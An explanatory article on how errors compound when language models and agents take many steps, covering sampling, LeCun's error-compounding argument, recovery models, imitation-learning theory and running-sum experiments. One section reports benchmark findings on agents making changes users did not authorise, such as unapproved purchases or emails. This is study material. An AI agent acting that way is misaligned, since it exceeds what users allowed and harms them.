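# Constraining language model outputs so that errors do not compound over many steps

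## How a language model takes many steps, and where its output can be constrained

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A separate procedure picks one piece, usually at random, and adds it to the passage, and the computation starts again. Chatbots run on this loop, and so do programs that write software or book travel with little supervision. Because the model's output becomes part of its input, an early mistake feeds into everything after it, and a single mistake can ruin the result of a long task. Engineers therefore constrain the process at many points, from rules that remove unlikely pieces before the random pick to software that holds back a payment until a person approves it.

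### From context to token

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of them. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces the next token, including the user's request and the model's own output so far. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the computation. The network turns the context into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

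$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, an adjustable setting. At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The exponential function is always positive, so every token has some chance of being selected, even one that makes no sense in context.

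The simplest way to choose a token from these probabilities is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. It is predictable but tends to fall into repetitive loops. Most deployed systems instead use sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided so that each token has a piece as long as its probability. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.45, its piece is the longest, but the dart lands elsewhere 55% of the time.

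Suppose a model is writing a departure date and has written "November". It gives the next token a probability of 0.90 of being "12", which is what the user asked for, 0.07 of being "21" and 0.03 of being "2". At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. At a temperature of 0.5, they become roughly 0.993, 0.006 and 0.001, so a wrong date is less likely but still possible.

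Once drawn, the token joins the context, and the model computes the next probabilities from the longer text. Nothing in that text records that "21" was an unlikely draw. Aboulalaâ estimates that the implausible tokens together typically have a probability of a few percent per draw, which makes at least one of them almost certain in a text of 500 tokens, and argues that a single one "derails everything that follows". That describes well what happens when the token is a date, but it is too strong as a general rule, since a clumsy word in an email usually does no harm and models sometimes correct themselves.

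### Steps, tasks and agents

Most single tokens can't sensibly be called right or wrong. The smallest unit that can is a step, such as a move in a puzzle, a line of arithmetic, or a request to an outside program. A step usually takes many tokens, and a task is larger still. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state together with a criterion that someone can check.

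An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to another program, such as a flight search. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to write its next call. The trajectory is the full record of outputs, actions and results, in order.

Take an agent with the instruction to arrange a trip to Lisbon, leaving on 12 November, for three nights. It needs six tool calls:

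1. Read the traveller's profile (home airport, passport name, payment card).
2. Search for flights on the departure date.
3. Book a flight from the results.
4. Book a hotel for three nights from the day of arrival.
5. Book a car from the airport.
6. Email the itinerary to the client in Lisbon.

In call two, the agent enters the wrong date, "21 November". The search program accepts it because it is a valid date, and returns a list of real flights. The agent books one of them in call three, reserves a room from the 21st in call four, and arranges a car to meet the plane in call five. In call six, it emails the client and accurately states when the traveller will land. Although the trip is useless, each of the last four calls is correct given what was in the context.

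In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) count a step as correct if it makes the right change to the current state, even when that state was already wrong. By this count, one of the six steps in the flight-booking example is wrong. Comparing each call with the ideal trip would give five wrong steps. The step error rate, the probability that a given step is wrong, therefore depends on which convention is used. The first is more useful here because it separates making an error from inheriting one.

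The task success rate is the probability that the whole task ends correctly. In the simplest model, which assumes that errors are never repaired, it is the product of the success probabilities of all the steps. Real agents can recover from some errors, which means returning to a correct state. For example, the agent might reread the request after call three, cancel the flight and search again. A run that includes a recovery fails a test that requires every step to be correct, but passes one that checks only the outcome.

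Models have more trouble recovering from an error when nothing outside them indicates that something is wrong, as in the Lisbon case. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unaided, and sometimes make it worse, while correction works better with an external check. They also describe a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, answered 66% of questions correctly and repaired 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest answered 94% correctly and repaired only 16.7%. One explanation is that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper and so harder to correct. Three models are too few to support that explanation strongly, but the result is a reason not to assume that better models will fix their own errors.

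A single success rate also does not measure how consistent an agent is. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of simulated airline and shop assistants, introduced pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, requires at least one success in k runs. If an agent attempts the Lisbon booking eight times in a test environment and gets it right six times, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions, test them and keep one that works, but it does not suit a travel company, which cannot buy several tickets and keep only the right one.

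If the runs of a task are independent, pass^k for that task is its single-run success rate raised to the power k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives this identity and includes the caveat that real runs often depart from it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists some of the causes, such as a shared prompt template or shared cached data.

### Three kinds of bad output

The wrong date could have come about in more than one way, and the cause decides which remedy has a chance.

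The error may have come from an unlikely sample. The model gave "12" a probability of 0.90, but the sampler picked "21". Another attempt would very likely be correct, so lowering the temperature or sampling several times helps.

The wrong date may instead have been the model's most likely output. Suppose the user wrote "12/11" to mean 12 November, but the model read it in the American order and gave 11 December a probability of 0.90. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the chance of the wrong date to about 0.99, and repeated attempts would mostly agree on it. A high probability means that the continuation is typical of the text the model learned from, not that it is true.

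Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors of this sort in three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They picked trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the surrounding prompt until it gave a false answer. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting errors came with high certainty, and these high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more consistently than the others. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also classes some high-certainty errors as systematic rather than random. Results from small models answering trivia are a poor guide to the rate of such errors in a current agent. There is still reason to expect some in any model, because according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

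The remaining kind of failure is an action that the agent carries out correctly but was not allowed to take. The agent gets every date right and then sends the client an itinerary that the traveller wanted to keep private, or buys a non-refundable ticket when the request was only for options. The text of the output contains no error. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 frontier models each attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, at temperature 0. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 15.2% of all runs included at least one change that the user had not authorised. More than half of those violations came from deliberately ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two messages fitted the description. On these requests, any action before a clarifying question counted as a violation. The 156 unambiguous tasks give a cleaner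 measure: 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal also included an unauthorised change.

Disallowed actions therefore account for a minority of failures, at least in tests. In the 2,640 trials of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which used business tasks with explicit prohibitions, 91.2% passed every check for forbidden behaviour, and most of the failures were incomplete work. But checking only the outcome can miss disallowed actions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, would pass an agent that processed a return without the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

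### Where a constraint can act

Constraints differ in how much has already happened when they act, and so in what they can observe.

| Where the constraint acts | What it can observe | What it can do about "21 November" |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | The probability of each candidate token, given the text so far | Exclude "21" if its probability is low enough |
| The form of an output | The text so far, and a grammar or schema for the whole output | Nothing: both dates are well formed |
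| A whole step | One finished step, and other attempts at the same step | Outvote it, if most attempts say "12" |
| A partial solution | All the steps so far, and a verifier's judgement of them | Compare the plan with the request and go back |
| An action on the outside world | The proposed call, its arguments, earlier calls and any written rules | Hold the booking until the traveller confirms it |

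The single-token methods in the top row generally need the model's scores or probabilities, which many developers cannot get. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, note that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold them. The provider then applies the method itself and leaves customers a few settings to adjust. These settings are disappearing too. The interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1.0, and Aboulalaâ observes that several frontier models now reject any other value. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that have no effect on the model. Methods that treat the model as a black box and work on whole or partial outputs do not have this problem.

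To constrain the form of the output, a parser checks it as the model generates it and allows only tokens that could still lead to valid output. This can guarantee that the second call contains a date in the right format. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that a well-formed call can still name the wrong tool or carry a wrong argument.

A constraint that judges a finished step, or a chain of steps, needs something to compare the work with. Comparing several attempts at the same step can catch slips, which differ between attempts, but it works poorly for a confident mistake, which most of the attempts will share. A verifier, a program or model that judges whether work is correct, can catch a confident mistake if it has information that the first model lacked or misread, such as the traveller's calendar.

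A check on a proposed action can use the whole history of the run. In *AgentLTL* (2026), the check receives the proposed tool call and the trajectory so far, and can either halt the run or return an error message that lets the agent try again. The history matters because some rules apply to sequences of calls. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that must email each attendee once after every change to an event, which could not be enforced by checking each call in isolation. A check enforces only the rules written into it. The airline software in *τ-bench* rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it relies on the agent to enter how many bags the customer must pay for, even though the written policy also determines that number.

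A rule also has to be enforced. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model, and graded each constraint by how firmly it is enforced. An instruction in the prompt never to buy without approval is only a request. Code that rejects an unapproved purchase is firmer, and an agent with no purchasing tool cannot break the rule at all. The study found that 48% of the model outputs decided what the program did next or were themselves executed, and 73% of those never reached a person. Yet 67% of the constraints placed in prompts were only requests. Without looking at the code, the researchers also worked out which constraints each call should have, and found that 63% of them were unmet. Unlike the 67% figure, this one depends on the researchers' view of what a call needs.

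Once an action has taken effect, the only constraint left is to undo it, and trying to undo it can cause more damage. If the third call books a flight but the confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent records a failure, and an automatic retry buys a second seat.

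## The argument that small errors multiply with length

When errors are never repaired, every added step lowers the task success rate. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta, has used this arithmetic since 2023 to argue that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it, are "doomed". Published notes titled *Objective-Driven AI* record the formula in his keynote at MIT in July 2023. In a Harvard lecture the following March, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

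$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

At e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer is correct less than 1% of the time. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide. His redesign uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of whole sequences of actions, then picks the sequence that minimizes an objective function.

The slide gives no value for e. A value of 1% per token can't be right for current models, which often write thousands of tokens of working code. Under the formula, a 2,000-token answer is correct half the time if e is about 0.00035. But for any e above zero, the formula still predicts that nearly all answers will be wrong once they are long enough.

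### How far a small gain in accuracy goes

The formula can also be turned round to give the length of task that a system can manage. Let p be the probability that one step is correct, and s the success rate that the user wants. A task of H steps succeeds with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon formula, which Sinha and colleagues derive:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

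With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is 68.97, so the probability of success falls below one half at step 69. With p = 0.999, that happens at step 693.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% task success | Steps at 90% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the horizon H at 50% success is roughly 0.693/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The slope of this curve is 0.693/(1 − p)², so the same gain in p extends the horizon far more for an accurate system than for a poor one. Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the horizon, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

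Sinha and colleagues see grounds for optimism because raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, and then to 99.75%, doubles the length of task the system can finish each time, even though the second gain in accuracy is smaller. Razied, a LessWrong user who defended LeCun's argument, saw the same fact as a drawback. In a comment quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, Razied calls halving the error rate "a truly outstanding feat" that "merely doubles" the coherent length. Which view is right depends on how hard it is to halve the error rate again, which the formula does not include.

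*Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026), a draft blog post by a Stanford researcher, suggests that large AI companies may have used more data and computing power to halve the error rate many times, until the usable horizon exceeded what most users need. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to watch nearly every step, and by 2026 long unattended runs were routine, but the same change would occur if models made as many errors as before and repaired more of them.

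### A constant rate and independent errors

In an earlier post, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions, which are that the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. According to MCnad, in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, LeCun acknowledged at least the independence assumption in a keynote at the AI Action Summit, where he qualified the claim with the words "assuming independence of errors".

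The constant rate is plainly false for tokens. In the Lisbon booking, the token "12" could go wrong and would ruin the trip if it did, while most of the words in the email to the client could hardly do either. Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a reply to LeCun on this difference. They divide an output of n tokens into k key tokens, where the important decisions fall, and the rest, and give each group its own error rate:

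$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If a 1,000-token output has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the other tokens are never wrong, the output is correct 61% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had an error rate of 1%, it would be correct 0.004% of the time.

How success changes with length then depends on how k grows. Arbuzov and colleagues describe three cases. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success declines as a power of n, far more slowly than an exponential. If k grows with the square root of n, success declines faster than a power of n but more slowly than an exponential. If k stops growing, success levels off. They favour slow growth, but they also put key tokens at 5–10% of the total, and a fixed share means that k grows in proportion to n. Success then still declines exponentially, and the 61% in the example becomes 0.7% at 10,000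 tokens. The ordinary tokens must also be almost perfect, because an error rate of one in 10,000 would spoil most outputs of that length.

The evidence for the key-token account is indirect and comes from other researchers' work. One study found that about 9% of tokens in natural documents become much easier to predict when the model can see distant context, but these may not be the tokens where generated text goes wrong. The account is also less reassuring for agents than for essays. Nearly every tool call contains a date, a name or an amount that has to be right, so the number of key tokens grows with the number of calls.

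Errors are not independent either, though the formula doesn't require full independence. It requires only that the chance of an error at each step be e, given that all earlier steps were correct. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and produce no errors, while the tenth has an error rate of 10% per step. The average error rate on the first step is 1%, but 90% of tasks reach step 100 without a mistake, whereas the formula gives 37%. The runs that survive are mostly the easy ones, so the hazard rate, the chance of an error at the next step given none so far, falls over time. Error rates can also rise with length, as Sinha and colleagues found when they measured step accuracy over longer runs.

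Arbuzov and colleagues treat the success of voting as further evidence against LeCun. They argue that if errors occurred independently, several attempts would just produce several wrong answers. This doesn't follow, because voting can work even if every attempt fits LeCun's formula. When 40% of attempts are right and the wrong ones are spread across many answers, the right answer wins the vote.

### What recovery changes

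The argument's most important assumption is that errors are permanent. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought the observation that "inner monologue works" was enough to refute LeCun. A model that writes out its reasoning sometimes reaches a wrong intermediate answer and corrects it before giving the final one. The probability of a wrong final answer then rises with the error and falls with the correction, which the formula does not allow. The example shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens.

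Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a chain of two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system that is on track leaves it with probability a, and one that is off track returns with probability b. The chance of being on track therefore changes from one step to the next as follows:

$$P_{t+1} = (1-a)\,P_t + b\,(1-P_t)$$

In the long run, $P$ settles at b/(a + b). Miranda gives no values, but suppose for illustration that the system has a 1% chance of going off track at each step (a = 0.01) and, once off, a 20% chance of returning (b = 0.2). It then stays on track for 100 steps on average and off for five, so it is on track 0.2/0.21, or 95%, of the time. A task of 1,000 steps is as likely to end in a correct state as one of 100. If the system could never return (b = 0), that chance would fall to 37% after 100 steps and keep falling towards zero.

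Recovery raises the chance that the task ends well, but it does not make mistakes rarer. The chance of 100 steps without an error is still 37%. The final outcome is the right measure for a mathematical proof or a computer program, where the author can delete a bad line without harming anyone.

Repair helps less when some errors are permanent. Suppose that one error in ten is a payment or an email that the agent can't take back, and the other nine are repairable as before. After 1,000 steps, the chance of being on track is about 37%, the same as the plain formula gives after 100 steps. The chance again declines exponentially, at a rate set almost entirely by the irreversible errors. Making one dangerous action reversible can therefore help a long-running agent more than preventing many harmless slips.

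A recovery probability of 0.2 also assumes that the system detects the error. In the Lisbon case, the chance of recovering at each step may be close to zero until the traveller sees the itinerary. Miranda therefore has in mind systems with a hard checker, a program that definitively classifies a step as valid or invalid, such as the one in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. When the checker rejects a step, the model goes back and tries another.

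If each attempt at a step has a 1% error rate and a checker catches every error, the chance that three independent attempts all fail is one in a million. A task of 1,000 steps would then succeed 99.9% of the time. This calculation also depends on independence, so it does not hold for confident mistakes, which the model is likely to repeat on each attempt. The checker tests only whether a step is valid, so it can accept one that does not help complete the task.

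So far this is a calculation about an imagined system. Miranda's post proposes plotting success against length for models with a checker to see whether the exponential or the two-state chain fits better, but it reports no data. *Why Energy-Based Models?* calls the formula "a motivation, not a theorem". It also questions the evidence that LeCun's slide cites, a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues. On Miranda's reading, accuracy in those experiments fell on problems that chain more operations together, rather than on longer text as such.

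### Learning only from an expert's successes

LeCun's formula doesn't cover what happens after the first error. Robotics researchers had already studied this, and the answer depends on how the system learned. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each state the expert visited. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, in which the human writer is the expert and the text so far is the state.

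A learner's mistakes take it to states that the expert never visited. For example, a good driver's records hardly ever show a car drifting towards the verge. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a 2010 bound by Ross and Bagnell on the extra cost of such mistakes. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the expert's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The bound contains T² because both the number of chances to make a first mistake and the number of steps left to go wrong afterwards grow with T.

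If a learner with an ε of 0.001 fails at every step after its first mistake, it makes 4.9 mistakes on average over 100 steps. It would average 0.1 if mistakes had no after-effects. Doubling the task to 200 steps nearly quadruples the average, to 18.8.

In language models, this mismatch is called exposure bias. During basic training the context is always genuine text, but in use it increasingly consists of the model's own output. Razied gives the example of a model that is writing chess commentary and mistakenly reports that a player has lost the queen. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue from it and goes on as if the queen were gone.

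Razied also argued, without using LeCun's formula, that such drift is inevitable. If the model's probabilities differ at all from those of human text, then as a sample from the model gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable as human text than a typical human passage of the same length. The LessWrong post's author accepted the calculation but not the conclusion, because almost any two distributions over long sequences drift apart in this way, and a user wants each continuation to make sense, not to match what a human would have written. Neither measured anything beyond a few chess games, and Razied ended the exchange less convinced that language models were doomed.

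Ross and colleagues developed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to remedy compounding errors in robots. The program first learns from an expert's runs. It then acts for itself while the expert labels every state it reaches with the correct action. These labeled states are added to the training data, the program retrains on the whole set, and the cycle repeats. The training data therefore include the situations that the program's own mistakes produce. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

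The bound on the extra cost becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If the action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound proportional to T² again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) confirmed this limit by constructing cases in which even a learner that can query the expert does no better than behaviour cloning.

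Applying DAgger directly to language models would require people to correct an enormous number of mistakes made by the model. Razied thought the dataset would have to be many times larger than the internet. The LessWrong author replied that it might need to cover only small deviations, provided the model corrected each one before it grew. Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, provides some of the same benefit with less human effort, because the model attempts tasks itself and learns from a score instead of an expert's corrections.

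Plain behaviour cloning looks better in later theory than the T² bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed training with the logarithmic loss, the standard objective for language models, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the expert's actions. They proved that if the whole output receives a single bounded score, the number of expert examples needed for a given quality does not have to grow with length. Each example is a complete run, so examples of longer tasks contain more training data, which the logarithmic loss uses. In LeCun's terms, e can fall as the training sequences lengthen, which offsets the larger n. In simulated walking and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the task. Tests on generated text gave broadly the same result, though less clearly.

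The proof assumes that some version of the model matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues found that when none does, next-token training can settle on a version whose error grows with length, even if another version comes close to the expert. They also proved that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can fully avoid this. Another method can in principle, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

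A language model trained on the whole internet almost certainly can't represent its source exactly, so the less favourable theorem seems to describe its initial training better. Neither theorem covers the reinforcement learning that follows, or an agent that can run its code and read any error messages.

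## Running sums over many turns: how accuracy falls when the plan is given

LeCun's formula requires an error rate per step, which is hard to measure on ordinary tasks. When an agent fails to book a trip, the cause could be a bad plan, a missing fact, or a mistake in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only the third kind of failure is possible. They give the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99, and then name one word per turn. The model has to look up the word's number, add it to the running total, and reply with only the new total.

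Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. The correct running sums are 88, 57 and −7. If the model replies 88, 47 and −17, only the second reply counts as an error, because the third correctly subtracts 64 from 47. Turn accuracy is the share of correct updates at a given turn. Task accuracy is the share of runs in which the model has made no mistakes up to that turn.

The main experiment used seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 100 runs each. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that would not have happened until turn 69. The horizon formula gives an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn for a fall to one half in 15 turns, which is higher than the first-turn accuracy would suggest.

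The models' accuracy stayed close to perfect over long runs when the researchers tested lookup or addition alone. When they supplied each number directly and asked only for the running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the model also had to look up the numbers. Larger models stayed accurate for longer on the full task, even though it requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

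The result bears on a dispute about why models fail on long puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues reported that models that solve short puzzles fail completely on longer versions, and took this as a sign that their reasoning collapses. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in those tests followed the right plan for many steps before going wrong, which suggests faulty execution. Their own task shows that execution can fail even when the plan is given, but it doesn't prove that execution is what failed in the puzzles.

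### Long context and earlier mistakes

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The two likely causes were the longer context and the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. These increase together in a normal run, so the researchers separated them by rewriting the chat history. They replaced the model's earlier replies with made-up ones in the same format, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories all had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

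With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. Larger models lost less, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, even in the largest models. A model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

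They suggest that the effect arises because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, which is also why a few worked examples in a prompt can teach it a task. After a long list of wrong sums, the most likely continuation may be another wrong sum. The experiment shows the effect but does not test this explanation.

Self-conditioning can't explain why task accuracy fell so early, because a run stops counting as correct at its first mistake, and until then its history contains no errors. The early fall must come from the basic difficulty of the update and from growing length. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, when the system might still have recovered. In Miranda's two-state chain, it lowers the chance of recovery and makes further errors likely even if the first one is repaired but stays in the context.

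How much accuracy falls with length depends on what each step requires. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, add two numbers, and flag any code that had appeared before. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong. A count that goes up by one is easier to continue than a sum that requires a lookup and a two-digit addition.

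Accuracy at flagging repeated codes did fall. Even in runs with no earlier mistakes of any kind, the error rate rose after step 200, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. This suggests that self-conditioning was not the only cause, though eight errors are weak evidence. The later steps were also harder by design, because only they could contain codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier.

### What thinking changes

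A thinking model is trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models and repeated the rewritten-history test, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the history was all correct or all wrong.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a right answer, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh, and in the reasoning that the researchers inspected, it did not refer back to its earlier answers. Gemma 3 models prompted to think step by step still self-conditioned, although that test is less clean because the researchers had to fabricate the reasoning in the history as well as the answers.

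Removing old reasoning from a model's context can make the model fail. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, which turns any text into a 32-character code. The model made 196 tool calls in a fixed order and carried four large numbers from one call to the next, while the tools did the arithmetic. Through one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code produced the right one. Another 71 runs produced none, some of them because the researchers aborted them during development. When Pai and Xian deleted the model's reasoning from earlier calls, the success rate collapsed, and moving the same words into the visible part of the message did not help.

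In the running-sum task, the last correct reply contains everything the next turn needs from earlier turns. In the MD5 task, the model must also keep its place in a long procedure and rearrange the four numbers after each round. That may be why only the running-sum model could work without its old reasoning. But the MD5 model also failed when its reasoning was moved, which suggests that it depends on the reasoning being in the same position as in training.

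Thinking also raised the number of steps a model could do in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues sent many words at once, asked only for the final sum, and searched for the longest list that each model added up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got past six words, while the leading thinking models of 2025 did far better.

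| Model | Steps in one reply at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the plain formula to the step counts, so it is only a rough guide. Cost limited the tests of these models to between 20 and 50 runs. A network could also, in principle, add a list in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of 2×2 matrices, which are harder to shortcut. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and thinking again let the models handle substantially longer chains.

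Newer models have replaced all four in the table, but evidence from a different task suggests that length is still a problem. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code that simulates events in a 3D scene. In one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a similar decline when run inside Anthropic's coding agent. Astra declined least when run inside OpenAI's coding agent. These scores don't give an error rate per step, and each stage may be harder in a 13-stage scene than in a three-stage one.

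### Attempts to hold the total steady

Lowering the temperature did not solve the problem. The main runs used a temperature of 0.7 for the Qwen3 models and 0.6 for the Gemma 3 models, and a repeat at temperature 0 showed the same trends. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most probable token, so the wrong totals in those runs did not come from sampling improbable tokens, and a rule that removes such tokens would not have prevented them.

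Voting on the outputs improved accuracy only slightly, and much less than step-by-step reasoning did. For each turn, Sinha and colleagues sampled enough direct answers from Gemma 3 12B to match the token count of step-by-step reasoning, then took the most common total. One likely reason for the small gain is that all the samples were generated from the same history, so they tend to be wrong together. Voting suits isolated steps better, such as the single arithmetic operations that Pai and Xian gave to separate copies of a model in another version of their test.

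Asking the models to check their previous total before each update gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better in the early turns, but the checks used up their context and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Deleting all but the most recent turns did help. Gemma 3 12B sustained the sum for longer, and shorter windows worked better. Part of the gain may simply come from a shorter context. The method is safe here because nothing older than the last total matters, but an agent that deleted its early turns might lose the traveller's original request.

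A less drastic option is to leave the history unchanged and restate the important value. Serval raised the model's count by 10 at one point in each of 20 runs. The model never corrected the error and went on counting accurately from the wrong number. Under the running-sum experiment's scoring, this is one inherited error and no new ones, but the final count is still wrong. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

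Serval then made the task harder by inserting a block of irrelevant text before every record. The count went wrong within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs, although the additions were about as accurate as before. When every message also included a reminder, the count went wrong in none of the runs. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, and four of those eight later lost it again.

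These results come from one small model run without thinking, and an outside program supplied the true count. They still suggest a simple precaution for agents, whose contexts fill up with irrelevant tool output: software can keep the departure date in a separate record and repeat it before every call. The record has to be correct, because the model will probably follow it even if it is wrong.

### The check on agents

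To find out whether self-conditioning occurs outside arithmetic, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They looked for failures in which the agent repeated an earlier mistake or built on one. They estimated that such failures made up about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text).

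These percentages are much weaker evidence than the results from the rewritten histories. An agent may repeat a mistake because it can't do the task, in which case a clean history would not help. Nobody reran these agents with the mistakes removed, and the researchers concede that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement.

They also say that success at running sums is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Real tasks offer many actions and often more than one good plan. Some also let an agent undo its mistakes, which earns no credit under the strict task score. Training on the task could also change the results, since the experiment doesn't show that the failures are built into the network's design.

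### Small errors in attention

The rewritten histories show what happens after a mistake, but they don't explain the first mistake. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that it comes from attention, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. To add two long numbers, a model needs only two digits and a carry at each step. If its attention is slightly inaccurate, all the other digits also contribute a little, and these contributions accumulate over a long input.

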